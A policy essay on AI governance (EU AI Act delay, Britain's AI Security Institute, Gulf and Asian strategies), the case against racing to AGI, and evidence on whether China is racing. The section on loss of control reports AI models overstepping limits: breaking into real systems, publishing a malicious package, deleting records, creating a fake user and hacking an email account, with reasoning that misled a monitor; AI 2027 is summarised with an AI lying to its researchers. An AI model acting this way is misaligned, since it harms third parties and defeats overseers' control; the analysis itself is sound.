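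Rights groups think Europe gave in. Liberties argues that the amendment accommodates industry and the American government, and complains that the Commission skipped an impact assessment. Amnesty International and its allies see it as part of a worldwide trend towards deregulation. Besides changing dates, the lawmakers weakened a duty on companies to make sure their staff understand AI, and simplified what a company must register when it decides for itself that its system is not high-risk after all. The Commission had wanted to drop that registration. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* calls the result harmful deregulation but credits campaigners with keeping the registration requirement.

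On the other reading, the EU gave companies more time to obey rules that it still intends to enforce. The National Law Review warns businesses against treating the amendment as a broad pause. Lawmakers also added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, and gave the AI Office sole charge of many products whose maker also built the underlying model. Above all, the delay does not directly affect the Office's powers over general-purpose models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out.

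The second reading is stronger on AGI, because the rules that address loss of control took effect on time, but the first is stronger for someone turned down for a job by an algorithm in 2027. The official excuse that standards were late is believable the first time. If they are late again and Brussels postpones the rules a second time, the delay will be hard to see as anything but a retreat.

Even the EU's rules on frontier models are only mildly precautionary. Precaution means accepting slower development so that people can understand or control the dangers first, but the EU lets developers release models without a regulator's approval. It relies on companies to assess their own risks and on the AI Office to identify poor assessments.

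The Office is small for that job. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that it had 145 staff, 38 of them on its AI safety team. Days before its new powers began, an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. A European association of small technology firms complained that Europe's response was "silence". The companies penalised will also be mostly American. When Brussels announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened serious consequences.

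The Office started quickly. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for developers of the riskiest models. Requesting information is a much milder step than ordering a company to withdraw its best model, and nobody yet knows whether Brussels would do that to an American company over Washington's objections.

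### Britain's bet on expertise

Britain published its AI Opportunities Action Plan four weeks before the Paris summit. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped organise the Bletchley summit, wrote it for the Labour government, which backed all 50 of his recommendations. He wanted Britain to make AI as well as buy it. The plan would increase publicly owned AI compute twentyfold by 2030, create "AI growth zones" with faster planning permission and better access to electricity, and set up a unit to help build British frontier AI companies. Clifford also wanted the government to keep funding its AI Safety Institute, which tests frontier models.

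Days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not deal with freedom of speech. The change brought Britain's vocabulary closer to Washington's, and many people concerned about bias in AI had reason to feel abandoned. But the institute kept working on the risk of losing control of AI systems. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend.

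The institute gives Britain a government team skilled enough that leading companies let it test their models, and money alone would not buy such a team quickly. The companies grant this access largely voluntarily. Labour had promised binding rules for the most powerful systems, and Pinsent Masons still cited that pledge after the Paris summit, but the government introduced no such law in 2025. Britain therefore has less legal power over frontier models than the EU, although it knows more about them than most governments do.

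### Four other answers

The other states in the table below have chosen different strategies. The table covers two Gulf states, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which have spent the most in the region.

| | Stated goal | Main instrument | View of AGI | Safety provision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Make AI in India and make it work for Indians | The IndiaAI Mission, worth about $1.2 billion, which subsidises compute and models in Indian languages | Not a national goal; practical uses come first | A safety institute announced in January 2025; guidelines that rely on existing law |
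| Japan | Be the easiest country in which to develop and use AI | The AI Promotion Act of May 2025; large subsidies for chipmaking | Not a national goal, though the founder of SoftBank campaigns for superintelligence | A safety institute; officials can investigate and advise companies, but the Act sets no fines |
| South Korea | Become one of the top three AI powers | State support for Korean foundation models; bulk purchases of Nvidia chips | A subject for state-funded research | A safety institute; the AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, with duties for models trained on very large amounts of compute |
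| Gulf states | Become world centres for AI and depend less on oil | Sovereign wealth, cheap energy and giant data centres built with American companies | No official target; they host and fund companies that pursue it | Mostly voluntary principles; American conditions on who may use the chips |

South Korea comes closest to the EU in treating very powerful models as a legal category. But its maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, a negligible amount for any company able to train such a model.

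Money has done little to free the Gulf states from dependence on the United States. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed one company in each of two Gulf states to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips, provided they met American security and reporting requirements. The companies could easily afford more chips, but they needed a US licence to buy them.

### How much these states can change

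These states' strongest source of influence is their place in the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan makes most of those chips, and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the fast memory used with them. Neither the United States nor China can currently reach the frontier of AI without at least some of these suppliers or a stockpile of their products. Capital is another source of influence. SoftBank of Japan and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, were among Stargate's first backers.

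These countries' customers matter most if the race is about adoption. David Sacks could reach his target of 80 percent of global compute only if countries like these bought American technology, and China wants many of them to build on its models, so they can ask for something in return. The EU can also use its market to influence what developers do elsewhere, because a developer that writes a safety procedure to meet EU rules will often find it easier to use the same one worldwide.

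The counterargument is that this leverage is hard to use. ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives Washington legal influence over where they go, and the Dutch government has restricted sales to China largely at American urging. South Korea and Japan rely on the United States for their defence. A government that withheld memory chips to win an argument about AI safety would threaten both its own exporters and its main ally. Abu Dhabi's money is useful to American companies, but they have other investors.

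Europe's rules mainly cover models that a company offers in the EU, which leaves a gap in the AGI race. A developer that kept its strongest system in California and used it only to speed up its own research might have very few obligations under them. People who believe in an intelligence explosion expect the decisive stage to begin this way. Gigafactories that open in 2028 would also be too late if AGI arrives in 2027, as some expect.

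These states therefore have much more influence over a long contest for customers than over a short race to AGI. The states that supply chips would be the exception, because they could slow both sides in a short race, but only if several governments acted together and accepted the losses. None of the national strategies of 2025 proposed doing this.

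## The case for precaution: no country should race to AGI

In 2025 the United States, China and the European Union disagreed about what they were competing for, but none of them proposed to slow the development of frontier AI. Some philosophers, AI researchers and campaigners did propose this, arguing that racing to AGI is against a country's own interests, even if it wins.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two assumptions shared by Leopold Aschenbrenner and others who favour a race: that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to protect themselves. The paper argues that if both are true, a race could provoke a war, end in loss of control of the AI, or destroy democracy in the winning country, and the winner would have to avoid all three.

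*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes a similar case about AGI, which it defines as AI at least as good as the most competent people in every cognitive field. The paper assumes, for the sake of argument, that AGI gives its holder a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.

The argument has little force against David Sacks's view of the race as a contest for market share. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. The argument is also weaker if AGI brings a large advantage that rivals can survive, because a government would then have some reason to hurry and its rivals would have much less reason to start a war. It is strongest against people who expect the most from AGI, such as Aschenbrenner.

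### War before the finish

Nuclear powers avoid attacking one another because each could retaliate. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could take that ability away from America's enemies. Katzke and Futerman ask what China or Russia would do if they learned that an American project was close to achieving this. If they waited, they could no longer deter an American attack. A limited attack on data centres or chip factories, by hacking or with conventional weapons, might seem less risky.

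Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States might avoid an attack by rivals on its superintelligence project. Rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, the project might stay secret, or rivals might expect to win the race themselves. Katzke and Futerman reject the first because the United States would then have nobody to race against. They think secrecy is unlikely, because a rival could monitor the project's electricity use, supply chains and researchers. The third requires a contest so close that nobody can spare time for safety. Better security could keep spies from stealing the American model and erasing the lead, but a rival might then have to use force to stop the project.

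They dismiss the first possibility too quickly. Aschenbrenner expected China to start racing later, and a country can sensibly start before a rival it expects to join the race.

Rendall and colleagues have broader doubts about preventive war. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have seen it, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. But the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and a government might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself at great speed. Both sides could also miscalculate, because AI is much harder to count than missiles, and enter a crisis expecting to win. The risk of war is therefore serious late in a race, when one side is visibly pulling away, and smaller before then.

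### Less time to keep control

Katzke and Futerman argue that the racers' own assumptions imply a greater risk of people losing control of superintelligence, though they take no position on how likely that is. A system able to defeat any army could also defeat its owner's army. It would also probably have to improve extremely fast to dominate rivals who are building AI themselves, which would leave little time to check whether methods that controlled one model still work on the next.

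It is hard to dispute how bad the loss of such a system would be. The point about speed is also a fair reply to Aschenbrenner, who expects such a leap. But rapid self-improvement would be dangerous even if only one country were doing it, so opponents of racing have to show how a race adds to the danger.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing takes time away from safety research. If a race doubled the speed of development, for example, each model might be the best available for six months instead of twelve. Researchers would then have half as long to study that model, or to use it for safety work, before a stronger one replaced it. As a result, they would know less at each new level of capability than they would have without the race.

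Defenders of speed rightly point out that safety researchers need powerful models to study and to help with their work, but a faster developer also reaches dangerous models sooner. It could compensate by giving safety research twice as much compute, though a developer in a close race has strong reasons to spend that compute on making its models more capable.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that much safety research tests models for dangerous abilities or hidden aims. Such tests are useful only if the developer can hold back a model that fails them. A developer determined to reach AGI first may learn that its model is dangerous and release it anyway.

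### Is loss of control speculative?

In 2025 critics could fairly say that fears of losing control rested mostly on theory and laboratory experiments. By late 2026 there was good evidence that capable models sometimes do serious harm that nobody asked for, though in every case people could still stop the system.

The best-documented cases come from Anthropic's security exercises, in which Claude models had to break into a fictional target and find a piece of secret text. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In four incidents, models broke into real organisations' systems.

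Claude Mythos 5 caused the most concern. It opened a free, disposable email account and used it to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public collection from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, and deleted records there. An internal research model stopped when it realised the systems were real, but when Anthropic re-ran it from earlier points, it usually continued the attack.

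In July, Anthropic explained that the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise, but in September it decided that it had trusted the models' stated reasons too much. Its researchers had edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, then run the model again. Mythos 5 acknowledged more possible harm but stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that its reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue. A new monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

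Other findings were more reassuring. The models kept to their assigned tasks, worked alone and did not try to hide their actions. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. In a simulated exercise based on the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to do severe harm about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic also found that its new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour.

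A separate case did involve deception. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet, which the institute had deliberately let it access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) recounts the AI researcher Paul Christiano's description of the case. The agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and a maintainer of the project obstructed it. The agent then created a fake user to argue that the request was reasonable, and broke into the maintainer's email.

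None of these incidents meets the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition of loss of control, which requires that people have no clear way to regain it. But they are real examples of a capable model acting against people's intentions and deceiving them, and sceptics can no longer say that none exist. It remains speculative whether a much more capable model would do so on a scale that people could not reverse.

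Christiano thinks that could happen soon. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, and later headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. In November 2026, shortly after joining the OpenAI Foundation's board, he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he meant AI systems would make the decisions on Earth and people would be unable to stop them. He called a takeover "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

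In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published by Patel (2026), Christiano said the risk for the next year alone was closer to 10% than to 1%. This is one expert's judgement, and nobody could calculate it from the incidents. He is well placed to judge, though, and a government need not accept his number to act on the warning. Even a 1% annual risk would be far higher than regulators accept from a nuclear power station.

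### Whoever controls the winner

Katzke and Futerman argue that even if the American project avoided war and its system obeyed perfectly, the people giving it orders, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China. The AI would refuse an illegal order only if its builders had designed it to put the constitution above its operators. Designing it that way would take legal and political work as well as engineering, and a hurried, secret project would leave little time for it.

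The danger of concentrated power is clearest for a single national project like the one Congress's advisers proposed. If five American companies reached superintelligence within weeks of one another, none could easily dominate the rest. Sacks welcomed close competition partly for that reason. But competing companies would find it harder to stop when a model looked dangerous. Racing countries therefore face a trade-off between concentrating power and risking loss of control, and need good laws beforehand to manage it.

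Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add two dangers that would remain even if AI were obedient. A series of disruptions could overwhelm a society's ability to respond, or competing firms and governments could hand over one decision after another to AI until people no longer had much influence. Preventing either depends on laws, institutions and public debate, and parliaments can't speed up to match faster progress in AI.

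### Starting a race and losing it

A country that starts a race can also lose it. Rendall and colleagues count being overtaken as one of their three main risks, along with war and loss of control. Racers usually treat this risk as a reason to go faster, overlooking how the rival will respond. If China is not yet racing to superintelligence, American talk of a race could persuade it to start, creating the competitor the United States feared. This argument fails if China is already racing or would soon have started anyway.

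*AI 2027* (2025), a work of fiction by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, is the best-known account of how such a race might go wrong. In 2027, an American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its research tenfold and builds a system better than any human AI researcher. Staff then discover that their AI has been lying to them about research that might expose its real aims. The news leaks, and company leaders and senior defence officials must decide whether to go back to a less capable model.

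The decision-makers' incentives all favour continuing. The evidence against the AI is "speculative but frightening", China is only a few months behind, and they would lose a lot of power if they slowed down. They could choose badly without being wicked or stupid. In one ending, they race on and humanity dies out. In the other, they slow down and people survive, but a small group gains lasting control.

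The scenario assumes that AI can automate AI research, that this greatly speeds up progress, and that the resulting system turns against its makers. It also assumes that China stays close and that a few people with a lot to lose decide whether to stop. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first and admit that much of the scenario is guesswork. The scenario is weak evidence that such a crisis will happen, but it is a good argument for not leaving the decision to people who would lose power by stopping.

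Vice President Vance read the AI 2027 scenario but was more worried about China. When an interviewer asked him about a pause in 2025, he said he didn't know, because China might continue and leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." A critic quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* thought this showed that the scenario had completely failed to make the White House take a pause seriously.

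### Four different demands

Opponents of a race to AGI want different things, but their critics often treat them as one group. The strongest demand is a ban. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published on October 22, 2025, called for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably.

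AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signatories on the first day. By November there were over 50,000, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, and President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

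The statement covers only AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, so a country could build a less capable AGI without violating it. It leaves open who would decide whether scientists agreed and how anyone would enforce the ban.

The institute also released a poll of Americans, reported in Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. In the poll, 64% wanted nobody to develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and only 5% supported the existing, unregulated approach. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow from the results, because someone can want regulation and still want to beat China. The 64% figure is better evidence of opposition to a race, but it doesn't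 show what people would want if China refused to wait.

A pause is a temporary stop, and its supporters disagree about when it should begin. In March 2023 the same institute asked for a six-month halt, which Silicon Valley ignored, as Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) recalls. In June 2026 Anthropic's Jack Clark and Marina Favaro proposed a way for leading developers and governments to slow down or pause together, Quartz (2026) reported. Developers would use it if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). Competition law could be an obstacle, because it might forbid rival companies to agree on a pause, as Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

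Christiano wants part of the pause to begin immediately, with developers halting work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. "I think they should stop that right now," he said, as quoted in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

The usual objection is that a pause helps whoever is less careful. Katzke and Futerman give an example that supports it. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of the superintelligence it is about to build, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it considers the two outcomes equally disastrous, a government concerned only with national survival would go ahead.

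Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that no rival is certain to race, and that one country's restraint makes the other's more likely. They do not say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. Both papers describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint if the other restrains itself. The objection is therefore much stronger against pausing alone than against a pause that both sides can verify. Christiano's proposal partly avoids the objection. He argues that without better security, China could steal a superintelligence while it was still improving, and American developers could then no longer risk slowing down, however alarming their models became.

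Others want development to continue more slowly, with strong outside checks. In July 2026 Kokotajlo's team published a sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which recommends a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Under the plan, companies in several countries would develop stronger AI gradually and keep almost nothing secret except their models' weights, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). By July 28, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies had signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI, according to a saved copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026). In September Anthropic also supported a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing AI development.

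Slowing down would delay benefits, and someone with an incurable disease has good reason to want AGI sooner. Plan A delays superintelligence until 2040, but Rodriguez and Cox report that it would still allow economic growth "roughly doubling every year". If so, most of the benefits would arrive during the slowdown, though that figure comes from an untested scenario. A bigger problem is that outside checks depend on good tests, and Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 could behave. A slower pace would give researchers time to improve the tests.

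The most modest demand is that countries cooperate on safety even while they compete on capability. Rendall and colleagues would rather avoid a race altogether, but they think joint safety research might succeed even if agreements to limit AI fail. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it had an interest in its enemy keeping those weapons under control. Similarly, no country today would gain from a rival losing control of superintelligence. But developers need time to apply safety research, so cooperation would work much better alongside a slower pace than as a substitute for one.

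## Is China racing to AGI?

The companies' case for reaching AGI first depends on there being a rival with the same goal, and much American policy is based on the assumption that there is one. If China's government is not trying to reach AGI first, the United States has more time than the companies say and gains less by hurrying. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted in 2025 that a race to AGI had begun.

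If China were not racing to AGI, the companies' argument for haste would weaken most, but parts of their case would still hold. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted only that China would start racing later, and Dario Amodei's argument for chip controls depends mostly on what China could do with the chips.

A government racing to AGI would believe that AGI was near and that building it first mattered, and would divert money, chips and people to the effort. Paying for some AGI research is a much smaller commitment. Intent is also separate from capability, because a country can stay near the frontier by copying others, or try its hardest and still fall behind.

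### Two readings of the same policies

The fullest case that Beijing is serious about AGI is *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, published in October 2025 by the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington. The paper argues that Chinese leaders are pursuing frontier breakthroughs and wide deployment together, so official talk of factories and hospitals does not show that they are indifferent to AGI.

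The best evidence for the view that China is racing to AGI comes from below the national level. In 2020, Beijing's city government and two ministries backed the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which aims to build agents with a person's core mental abilities. In 2023, Beijing promised to pool computing power and explore "new paths toward AGI", and Anhui province co-hosted a general AI competition with more than 300 teams. In April 2025, Shanghai issued an AGI programme, days before Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China had to win the advantage in AI.

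Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh takes the opposite view in his paper "The Most Dangerous Fiction". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes his argument that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that almost everyone who describes this one is in the West. He and Kristy Loke also wrote in The Wire China that China's top leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and that most influential policy advisers thought current methods were a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it.

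In early 2025, ChinaTalk presented the dispute as a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic, and judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially about the government. The Believer had some good evidence from the Party's newspaper, where Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed Xi on AI, had just written that the world was moving from weak AI to strong AI and called AI a "commanding height" in great-power competition. The Skeptic could cite an earlier article in the same newspaper, published after the Politburo used the term *tongyong rengong zhineng* in a 2023 statement. The term can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, and the article explained it as AI that can do many tasks.

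### What the documents contain

Much of the disagreement is about AI Plus, China's August 2025 plan for spreading AI through the economy. The Jamestown Foundation argues that the plan turned "AGI-linked targets" into national policy. But the English translation of the plan (State Council, 2025) never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and its numerical targets are for smart devices and AI agents. Jamestown links these targets to AGI by treating agents and large general models as an early, applied form of it. That definition is broad enough to include any government that encourages banks to use chatbots.

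Two passages near the end of AI Plus give Jamestown's view better support. The State Council wants researchers to explore several technical paths and new model architectures, and to achieve breakthroughs in "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing cluster technology". An AGI project would need both, but so would an effort to build better chatbots and run them for a billion people.

The 2017 national plan called for AI with "strong generalization capabilities". This phrase need not mean human-level AI, though Jamestown treats it as an early sign of AGI. In machine learning, generalisation usually means doing well on examples that were not in the training data, which narrow systems such as spam filters also have to do.

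The *15th Five-Year Plan*, which the government released in March 2026 to guide policy until 2030, is harder for the sceptics to explain. In a section on algorithms, the planners encourage work on agents, AI with a physical body and several other technologies, "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls it the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI.

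The translator seems to have added the word "actively". The Chinese sentence, reproduced in the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, has only "explore". Johanna Costigan, writing in DigiChina's collection on the plan, also points out that the noun is again *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which she translates as "general-purpose" AI. But China already had plenty of general-purpose chatbots by 2026, so planners who wanted to explore pathways towards such AI probably meant a more capable system.

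China's planners did not treat AGI as urgent. Costigan notes that the government's work report for 2026, which sets priorities for a single year, left AGI out. The five-year plan makes much firmer commitments to other technologies. Its list of frontier projects includes experiments with burning plasma for nuclear fusion and feasibility studies for a lunar research station. The list's AI entry covers chips, basic software, model design and interpretability. General intelligence appears only under brain science, where the planners want to build a "brain-inspired general intelligence system".

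That entry fits the views of some leading Chinese scientists. According to Transformer, Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing institute, doubts that larger language models will produce AGI and thinks AGI must be able to act in the physical world. The institute is therefore good evidence that China funds AGI research, but weak evidence that China is racing to build AGI with the approach American companies have chosen.

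AI is still important to Beijing. In the DigiChina collection, Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, compared with six in the 2021 plan. Arcesati, in *China’s next five-year bet on AI*, writes that Beijing regards AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology and that planners will bet heavily on robots and brain-computer interfaces. The planners are ambitious, but mostly about applying AI. The German Marshall Fund's *China’s Next Technology Push* gives the same interpretation of the plan.

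### Where the chips and the money went

Training the largest models takes many chips working closely together. By early 2025 American companies had clusters of about 100,000 chips, and no one in China was building at that scale, according to the Skeptic in ChinaTalk's debate. The Believer blamed American export controls. The Skeptic replied that China had added more than a million AI chips in 2024 alone, enough for several such clusters, but had scattered them across small data centres that often stood idle. The industry ministry named AGI in a funding round, but the projects it described were for data centres with just 1,024 processors.

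How China uses the chips it has is the most useful evidence about its intent, because a shortage cannot explain that choice. Kendra Schaefer explains in the DigiChina collection that local officials had rushed to build data centres to meet targets, often without enough demand. Beijing's remedy in the five-year plan is a national network that sends computing jobs wherever there is spare capacity. That would help thousands of firms with small jobs but do little for a single huge training run, because its chips must exchange data constantly.

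Transformer reported that by the spring of 2026 the Chinese government had still made no concerted effort to centralise compute. The possible exception is a line in the five-year plan about feasibility studies for ultra-large clusters. In July 2026, Huawei showed a system designed to link 8,192 of its chips.

Spending shows a similar difference in scale. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, for AI over five years. ChinaTalk calculated that this came to $28 billion a year in loans, bonds, insurance and equity, and that it also covered robotics, new materials and low-altitude aviation. Stargate's backers intended to spend an average of $125 billion a year on American data centres. Alibaba planned to invest 380 billion yuan, or $52.4 billion, over three years, the largest investment in AI infrastructure ever by a private Chinese company. Google spent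 slightly more than that in 2024.

Later figures are consistent with this. Investors put about $5.7 billion into Chinese AI companies between January and early September 2025, compared with around $100 billion in the rest of the world, according to data in Sheehan's *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*. In July 2026 Jordan Schneider, the founder of ChinaTalk, estimated in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute* that the rest of the world had 10 to 12 times as much AI compute as China. He also thought that Chinese leaders still saw AI as a normal technology with a lot of growth in it.

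These totals are weaker evidence of China's intent than the scattering of its chips, because a country that cannot buy the best chips will spend less on them, however much it wants AGI.

Several Chinese founders want to build AGI, including Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, Eddie Wu of Alibaba and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI. Yang has called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Robin Li of Baidu, by contrast, said that the best AI was still far from AGI and that nobody knew how to get there. ChinaTalk concludes that asking whether "China" is racing wrongly treats the country as a single actor. The same is true of the United States, where several companies pursue AGI with far more money than their Chinese counterparts, while the White House talks mainly about adoption and market share.

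The line between company and state has become less clear since then. According to Graylin and colleagues, DeepSeek was partly state-owned by July 2026, and its value rested partly on an expectation of long-term state support. DeepSeek's declared goal is AGI, so this is probably the best recent evidence for Jamestown's side. But DeepSeek also intends to keep publishing its models' weights, which would be odd if the project were meant to give China an exclusive lead.

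### How far behind Chinese models are

In 2025 the best Chinese models were usually six to ten months behind the best American ones, and by mid-2026 most estimates of the gap were between four and eight months. The most thorough measurement comes from the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind.

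CAISI borrowed its method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student and each task as a question, then estimates an ability for every model and a difficulty for every task. The chance that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between the two:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI estimated both from the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tasks, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then looked up when American models had first reached the Chinese model's level.

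On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time. DeepSeek's model performed roughly as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

The British government's AI Security Institute found a smaller gap in cyberattack capabilities. It put recent open models four to seven months behind the leading closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, according to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026). The open models it named, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, were both Chinese. The table shows how much the estimated gap depends on the test.

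| Tester and test | Chinese model | Lag behind American models |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, across five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek, on tests it selected | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 2 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, 70 narrow cyber tests | GLM-5.2 | 4.3 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, simulated attack on a company network | GLM-5.2 | Less than 7 months |

DeepSeek's reported scores seem to be real, since CAISI reproduced the one it checked. The difference comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on a university mathematics competition, and a test that both models nearly ace cannot show which is better. Developers may also have trained on published questions, deliberately or by accident. On a programming test that CAISI wrote and kept private, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Similarly, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2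 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test of its own.

Long tasks widen the gap further because mistakes accumulate, so two models that perform similarly on short questions can perform very differently on a day's work. If an attack has 32 steps and one failure ends it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 72% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish only 19%.

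Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, fits this pattern. On a simulated network attack with 32 steps, it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. Asked to exploit 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never gained full control, while the best models did so in about half the cases. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports both results.

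Copying American models may also make the gaps uneven. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* treats the weak cyber results as support for such accusations. The likely reason is that public versions of American models have safeguards against helping with attacks, so anyone copying their answers would get few good examples to train on.

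Such comparisons also leave out models that American companies keep for their own use, so the true gap may be larger. The gap has not closed steadily, either. By Schneider's rough estimates, the gap after ChatGPT's release was 18 months. It then fell to nine, rose to 12, and fell to about six in mid-2026.

The size of the gap is weak evidence of intent. Chinese developers have stayed within a year of the frontier with perhaps a tenth of the rest of the world's compute, which suggests that following takes much less compute than leading. They could do this whether or not their government had any interest in AGI.

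### Could there be a hidden programme?

The evidence so far comes from public documents and companies, and a government that wanted to win a race to AGI might keep quiet about it. The analyst Julian Gewirtz has asked whether the public stress on applications is a smokescreen. Sheehan accepts that nobody can rule this out. But he points out that AI Plus is the Party's main effort to mobilise scarce money, chips and talent, and thinks a government would be unlikely to aim it at applications if its real priority were AGI.

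China could easily hide a programme of a few hundred people with several thousand chips, which might do valuable research but could not match American training runs. A large programme would be much harder to hide. Estimates of the chip supply might miss a cluster of 100,000 chips, since that is only about a tenth of what China added in 2024, but the cluster would need a big, conspicuous building, a great deal of electricity and many of the country's best engineers.

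A hidden programme would also have to use worse chips. Chinese developers still train their best models largely on Nvidia's advanced hardware, which they reach through partners abroad. A government would be unlikely to run its most secret project in a foreign data centre, and practitioners told Graylin that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind. A hidden programme at home is possible, but it would probably be small or slow. Stealing a finished American model would take far fewer resources, and the evidence about clusters and budgets doesn't show whether China plans to try.

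### Could talk of a race start one?

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race story dangerous partly because it could become self-fulfilling, and Rendall and colleagues share this worry. Suppose Chinese officials keep hearing that the first country to build AGI will dominate the rest for good. They may doubt it, but being wrong would be disastrous, so they start a programme as insurance. American officials then point to the programme as proof that China had been racing all along.

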